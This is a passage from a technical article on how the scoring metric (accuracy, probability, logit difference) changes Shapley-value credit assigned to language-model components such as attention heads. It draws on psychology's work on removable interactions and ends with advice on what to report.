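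*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* places the most important heads elsewhere, in layers 8 to 16 of the 22-layer TinyLlama. Its scores come from attention patterns and do not depend on whether the model solves the 500 mathematics problems in the test, so this result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues.

### When accuracy is the right choice

Users usually care whether a model's answers are right, and accuracy measures this directly if the model always outputs its top choice. Like probability, accuracy requires no foil answer for comparison, and its credits are easy to interpret. A credit of 0.02 means that adding the component corrects two more answers per hundred than it makes wrong, averaged over the orders in which components can be added.

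Held and Yang give a technical reason to use accuracy as the score. Gradient-based methods need a differentiable score, so researchers who care about accuracy have to substitute another metric, such as loss. Shapley values can use accuracy directly because they need only the score of each coalition.

Researchers can also choose a test set to answer a specific question. Ghorbani and Zou scored a gender classifier by its accuracy on a set of faces with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They then removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values. On images not used to compute the values, accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly.

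In another experiment, the researchers scored Inception-v3 by the share of images of one class, such as zebras, that it recognised. They excluded the filters most important to overall accuracy from the ranking. Removing the top 40 remaining filters sharply reduced recognition of that class but left overall performance intact. In both experiments, the researchers measured something they wanted to change and checked that changing it did not ruin the rest of the model.

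Accuracy is useful as a final check on credits computed with another metric. A head may have a large credit in logits because it widens margins that are already large enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing the head will show whether any answers depend on it. If none do, the credit may still correctly describe the head's effect on the logits.

A newer study of code models, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), also uses accuracy as confirmation. It selects heads by their Shapley-based values on tasks such as completing string literals or closing brackets, then zeroes those heads and reports the net change in the number of correct completions. Improved and worsened answers can cancel out in a net change, so it helps to report the two counts separately, which requires no further runs of the model.

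## Separating the metric's effect from the model's own interactions

When two heads look redundant when the metric is probability, the cause may be the softmax curve or the way the heads affect each other. Psychologists have a similar problem when they infer a hidden quantity, such as how much a person remembers, from a score, such as the share of words recalled. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) shows which of their conclusions hold if the score is an unknown increasing function of the hidden quantity.

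### Interactions that a rescaling can remove

Loftus imagines a memory test taken 5 or 20 seconds after learning, under two conditions. Recall falls over time in both, but it falls further in the second. Whether people also forget faster in the second condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the probability of a correct answer. Loftus draws four possible curves for this relation. Under two of them, people forget faster in the second condition. Under another, they forget equally fast in both, and under the last they forget faster in the first.

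The same reversal can happen between two metrics for a language model. Suppose each of two heads alone raises the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.99. As before, the correct token and the foil are the only candidates.

| Heads left intact | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0 |
| either one | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| both | 0.99 | 4.60 |
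| Interaction | −0.27 | +0.61 |

The heads look redundant in probability and synergistic in logits, and a scale somewhere between the two would make them additive. Psychologists call an interaction *removable* if some strictly increasing function $T$ turns the score into a sum:

$$T(v(S)) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

With only two components, such a function is easy to find. If each component raises the score whether or not the other is present, $T$ can assign 0 to the lowest score, 1 and 2 to the middle scores (or 1 to both if they are equal), and the sum of the two middle values to the highest. So an interaction between two helpful components, measured in one context, cannot by itself show that they cooperate or replace each other.

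An interaction of zero can also depend on the metric. If the probability is 0.5 with neither head, 0.7 with either head alone and 0.9 with both, the interaction is zero in probability but +0.50 in logits.

Removable interactions are common in published research. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one year of a journal on ageing and classified only four as clearly impossible to remove.

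### Sign changes and order swaps

If an increasing rescaling $T$ makes the score $v$ additive, adding component $i$ changes $T(v)$ by the same amount $w_i$ in every coalition. Since $T$ is increasing, $v$ must also move in the same direction each time. So if a component raises the score in one coalition and lowers it in another, no increasing rescaling can make the score additive.

Another check compares two components, $i$ and $j$. If $T$ makes the components' effects additive, replacing $j$ with $i$ changes $T(v)$ by $w_i - w_j$, whichever other components are present. So if $i$ gives the higher score alongside one set of components and $j$ gives the higher score alongside another, no increasing rescaling makes the effects additive. Both checks test independence, a condition from conjoint measurement, which is a theory of when the order of a set of outcomes is consistent with adding up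 separate effects.

We can distinguish a real backup from saturation by checking whether adding one layer changes which of two others helps more. In an earlier example, layers D and E could each do the same job, worth 60 points of accuracy, while layer C added 10 points. Without E, the model scores 60 with D and 10 with C, so D helps more. With E, it scores 60 with D and 70 with C, so C helps more. An increasing function of the sum of the layers' separate contributions cannot produce this swap. The check needs a third layer because D and E alone would only show that the second one adds nothing, which saturation could also explain.

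In theory, a component that has no effect in one coalition and some effect in another also rules out a strictly increasing rescaling as the explanation. But Wagenmakers and colleagues class these cases as borderline, because it is hard to show that an effect is exactly zero, especially when performance is at chance or at its ceiling. If the score is accuracy, even additive components often contribute exactly zero, so only a change from helping to hurting counts as evidence of an interaction in the model.

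Researchers should also run the checks on each prompt separately. Suppose head H adds 2 logits on prompt 1 and subtracts 1 on prompt 2, both from a baseline of 0, and component K adds 4 logits on prompt 1 only. Their effects on the logits are additive. Yet H raises the average probability by 0.07 when K is absent and lowers it by 0.11 when K is present, because K already brings the probability on prompt 1 close to 1, so H can add little there. The sign changes because the logits are converted to probabilities, which is a nonlinear step, before they are averaged. Average logit differences avoid this problem because an average of additive scores is also additive.

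### Why passing the checks is not enough

A score can pass both checks and still not be additive on any scale. Suppose components W, X, Y and Z contribute 3.1, 2, 1 and 0.5, and every coalition scores the sum of its members' contributions, except that X, Y and Z together score 3.7 instead of 3.5. This score passes both checks, because every component helps in every coalition and no two components swap order. But W alone scores higher than X and Y together (3.1 to 3.0), while W and Z together score lower than X, Y and Z (3.6 to 3.7). On an additive scale, the weight of W would have to be both larger and smaller than the combined weight of X and Y, which is impossible.

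Loftus gives a similar example with two factors at three levels each. Here are the numbers relabelled as scores for two heads, each run at zero, half and full strength.

| | Head 1 at zero | Head 1 at half | Head 1 at full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 at zero | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Head 2 at half | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Head 2 at full | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The scores rise along every row and column, so the table satisfies independence. If some rescaling made the heads additive, 0.45 > 0.35 would mean that going from zero to half strength adds more for head 2 than for head 1, and 0.70 > 0.65 would mean the same for going from half to full. Going from zero to full should then also add more for head 2, but at full strength head 2 alone scores 0.50 and head 1 alone scores 0.55. In conjoint measurement, this is a failure of *double cancellation*. If the 0.55 were 0.40, as in Loftus's other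 example, a rescaling could remove the interaction.

When components are either on or off, a suitable $T$ exists exactly when some set of weights puts the coalitions in the same order as their scores. Once the coalitions are sorted by score, each neighbouring pair gives one linear condition on the weights. Ten components give 1,023 conditions on ten weights, which a linear programming solver can handle easily. However, real scores vary with the choice of prompts, and one trivial misordering is enough to fail this test. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) addresses the statistical problem of testing for removable interactions.

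Even if the scores pass the complete test, the interaction may come from the model. Suppose an MLP block adds up the outputs of several heads and saturates as the total grows. The logit difference is then itself a curved function of a sum, and an increasing rescaling could make it linear in that sum.

Unlike psychologists, language model researchers know the metric's curve and can score the same runs without it. An interaction that appears in probability but disappears in the logit difference came from the metric. If it remains, the softmax does not fully explain it, though another rescaling might remove it.

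### Ten heads in GPT-2 Small

The experiment on ten name-task heads in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* is a good case for these checks. It scores all 1,024 coalitions by average logit difference over 30 prompts, so each head's marginal contribution is known for all 512 coalitions of the other nine. The researchers repeated this with five samples of prompts. The table gives the average results for six of the heads.

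| Head | Role | Smallest contribution | Contribution with the other nine ablated | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | copies a name | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 | copies a name | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | copies a name | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 4.11 | attends to the previous token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 5.5 | detects repeated patterns | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| 8.6 | steers copying away from the repeated name | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |

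The first four of the ten heads change sign between coalitions, and the other six help in every coalition. Nearly all the reported quantities have standard deviations of at most 0.03 across the five samples, so the reversals in the three name-copying heads are well beyond sampling variation. Head 4.11's minimum is too close to zero to be convincing evidence of a reversal, especially since it is the lowest of 512 values.

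No increasing rescaling can therefore make this score additive. The non-additivity must arise inside the ablated model, where normalisation and compensation can both make one head's effect depend on the others. It can't come from the softmax, because the logit difference and the average over prompts are both linear in the logits.

The researchers suggest that head 9.6 behaves like a backup, so removing it helps when the main name-copying heads are intact. Alternatively, a name-copying head may copy the wrong name when the heads that steer it are ablated. The full table of coalition scores could help decide between these explanations because it shows where the negative contributions occur. It also allows an order-swap check on 45 pairs of heads, each with 256 coalitions of the remaining eight heads, for a total of 11,520 comparisons.

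The evidence for pairwise synergy is weaker. The researchers report synergy between head 5.5 and head 7.3, another steering head, and redundancy between 5.5 and head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens. All three heads help in every coalition, so an increasing rescaling could remove either interaction within any one context. Both are real interactions in logits, but calling them synergy and redundancy assumes that a logit is worth the same at every level of the score.

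Mean ablation adds some uncertainty because the mean outputs come from 30 other sentences and create unfamiliar inputs for later layers. Part of a sign change could be a response to those inputs. The researchers tested how much the choice of substitute matters for tabular and image models, but the results may differ for attention heads.

Because the effects are averaged over prompts, the sign changes prove only that the logit difference is non-additive on at least one prompt. Head 9.6 might always help on some prompts and always hurt on others, by amounts that vary with the coalition. Its average effect could then change sign even though its effect on each prompt does not.

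The results also depend on which heads are analyzed, since the model's other 134 heads stay intact throughout. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 26 heads, the effect of head 9.6 ranged from −1.06 to +0.35 and that of 9.9 from −0.57 to +2.04, so both still changed sign. But the effect of adding 9.6 when every head in the set was ablated changed from +0.15 to −0.30. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the correct name's logit, had the widest range of the heads that changed sign, from −2.02 to +1.78. The 26 heads form 67 million coalitions, and if the researchers scored only a sample of them, the true ranges are probably wider.

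### Learning the rescaling from the scores

Instead of asking only whether a suitable rescaling exists, one can try to estimate it. She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes *sparse isotonic Shapley regression*, which learns an increasing function $T$ together with the credits. It builds on the fact that ordinary Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem: they are the credits whose sums best match the coalition scores, subject to an exact match for the empty and full coalitions. She replaces each score with its transformed value and minimises

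$$\sum_{S} \omega(S)\Big(T(v(S)) - \sum_{i \in S}\gamma_i\Big)^2, \qquad \omega(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score of coalition $S$ minus that of the empty coalition, and $\gamma_i$ is the credit of component $i$ on the transformed scale. At most $s$ credits may be nonzero, and their squares must sum to 1. This last constraint rules out the trivial solution where everything is zero, but it also means the credits show only relative sizes and have no units.

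The algorithm alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Start with $T(v)$ proportional to $v$.
2. Hold $T$ fixed and improve the credits by gradient steps. After each step, keep the $s$ largest in absolute value, set the rest to zero and rescale.
3. Hold the credits fixed and sort the coalitions by score. Find the values of $T$ that never decrease along this order and best match the sums of the credits, by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order.
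4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

No step increases the error, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

In simulations with ten features, the method closely recovered six known transformations. It also worked on a game in which each coalition is worth only as much as its best member. A test on a model of Boston house prices compared two scores, the negative squared error and a curved function of it that is less sensitive to large errors. Switching to the curved score changed the ordinary Shapley values substantially, making distance to employment centres a leading feature instead of a minor one and turning several other features' credits negative. The new method's credits hardly changed between the two scores.

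This stability largely follows from the algorithm's design. The algorithm uses the values of the scores only in its starting point. After that, it uses only their order, which an increasing function does not change. The agreement shows that the algorithm removes a known distortion, but not that the resulting credits are right.

A prostate cancer dataset provides a more independent test. Ordinary Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third among the predictors of tumour volume, with over 10% of the credit, while She's method gave it almost none. Standard variable selection also drops this predictor, and its p-value in the full regression is about 0.6. But these tests measure what a predictor adds once all the others are known, whereas a Shapley value also credits information that predictors share, so the results may not conflict.

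The order of the scores may also not determine the credits. For example, if components X, Y and Z add 3, 2 and 1 logits and coalitions are scored by probability, credits in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 fit the order of the eight coalitions perfectly, but so do credits in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. Giving X all the credit also fits perfectly, because the algorithm lets $T$ have flat stretches and no coalition without X scores higher than one with X. More components narrow the possibilities. A researcher could run the algorithm from several starting points to see whether the credits change.

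The method also does not separate curvature caused by the metric from curvature caused by the model. She found that $T$ was strongly curved when linear regressions with correlated predictors were scored by the share of variance they explained. That curve reflected overlap between the predictors. In a language model, $T$ could likewise include the effect of saturation inside the network.

The experiments by She use simulated and tabular data, so researchers still need to test the method on model components. They could fit $T$ and the credits to some coalitions, then predict the order of the rest. Testing on separate coalitions also avoids an error that Birnbaum (1982) criticised in psychology, where researchers chose a transformation to reduce interactions and then tested for interactions without accounting for that choice. Some error will remain for the ten GPT-2 heads, because no single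 credit can describe a head that both helps and hurts.

### Comparing rankings under different metrics

A simpler approach is to compute attributions under several metrics and compare them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) did this for prompt tokens, using the logit, log-probability and probability of the generated token. It used 120 factual questions and the language model OLMoE-1B-7B.

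| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap among the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

These figures do not apply directly to components, because the experiment attributes predictions to input tokens and uses gradients instead of ablation. The method, Integrated Gradients, moves the input embeddings from zero to their actual values in small steps and averages the gradient over those steps.

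The last row of the table is surprising, because for a single output token

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p.$$

At any one input, the two gradients differ only by the factor $p$, which is the same for every prompt token. Multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number cannot reorder them, yet Nguyen gives $p$ as the reason the rankings differ.

Switching the metric from log-probability to probability can change how tokens rank, because $p$ changes along the path. Suppose one prompt token raises the log-probability from −4.1 to −1.1 early on the path, and another raises it from −1.1 to −0.1 near the end. The earlier token gets three times as much credit as the later one in log-probability, but less in probability (0.32 versus 0.57).

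Combining output tokens can also change the ranking. The answers were up to 16 tokens long, and summing the attributions for all of an answer's tokens would give more weight to those the model was surer of, because of the factor $p$. Nguyen does not specify how the rankings combine the output tokens.

Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. The attributions should sum to the change in the logit between the zero input and the real one, but for this model the median error was 47% even with 200 steps. Comparing two runs that use the same score but different numbers of steps would show how much numerical error alone changes the rankings.

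Comparing component rankings would be more informative. If some increasing rescaling makes the score additive, then on a single prompt with fixed substitutes, Shapley values rank the components in the same order under every strictly increasing metric. So if the logit difference and the probability calculated from it rank components differently, the score must contain an interaction that no such rescaling can remove. This probability has to be $\sigma(u)$, which depends only on the correct token and the foil. Probability over the full vocabulary also depends on other tokens, and that alone can change the ranking.

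### Artifact or answer

She argues that apparent non-additivity often comes from a distorted score rather than the model's logic, so credit that depends on the metric is an artifact to correct. Loftus similarly calls response probability "not intrinsically interesting" except for what it reveals about memory. Kumar and Chandran instead hold that changing the score changes the question being answered. Nguyen also treats the score as part of the question, along with the output being explained, the process that generates it, what stays fixed and which features can receive credit.

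The two heads in the earlier example each add 2 logits to a baseline of 0 but look redundant in probability. If the model samples its answers, ablating both heads loses more than twice as many correct answers as ablating one, so the redundancy correctly describes the model's behaviour. It does not imply that the heads do the same job inside the model.

The metric-dependent credit thus correctly describes the output, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of the mechanism. A claim that two heads back each other up should hold in logits. The claim is even stronger if the scores contain an order swap, as they did for layers D and E.

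Correcting for the metric can hide how much a group of components affects the model's behaviour. Sparse isotonic Shapley regression can return the same credits for a group of heads worth 1 percentage point and another worth 50, as long as the coalitions rank in the same order. A researcher deciding which heads to remove needs to be able to distinguish these two groups.

Loftus's argument is also more compelling in psychology, where researchers have to guess the curve between memory and recall. Language model researchers can read the logits directly, so they can report the effect in both logits and probability without choosing one as the true credit.

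### What to report

Shapley credits always sum to the difference between the full model's score and its score with every component under study ablated, so the sum is not very informative without those two scores. A rise from 40% to 67% and a rise from 72% to 99% both give a sum of 27 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 1.1 nats in the first case and 3.7 in the second. A report should therefore give both scores, as well as the substitute used for ablation.

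Researchers reporting Shapley credit should state the units, such as nats of log-odds, nats of loss per token or percentage points, and whether positive credit means that the component helps. If they use the logit difference, they should specify the foil. If the substitutes are random, they should state whether they averaged before or after applying the metric.

An average credit should be reported with its spread over prompts, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and the share of prompts on which the credit is negative. The range of marginal contributions across coalitions is just as useful. Without it, a reader cannot tell a head like 9.6, which can lower the logit difference by more than a logit, from one that never has much effect. Estimating Shapley values already produces these contributions, although a sample of coalitions may miss the extremes.

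Finally, the report should include a second metric calculated from the same runs. For X, Y and Z, a reader could then see that X's share of the credit is 50% in logits and 55% in probability.

To allow further comparisons, researchers can save four numbers for each prompt and coalition: the correct token's logit, the foil's logit, the highest logit among the wrong tokens, and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. These are enough to calculate the logit difference, probability, loss and accuracy. For 1,024 coalitions and 30 prompts, they take up about half a megabyte.
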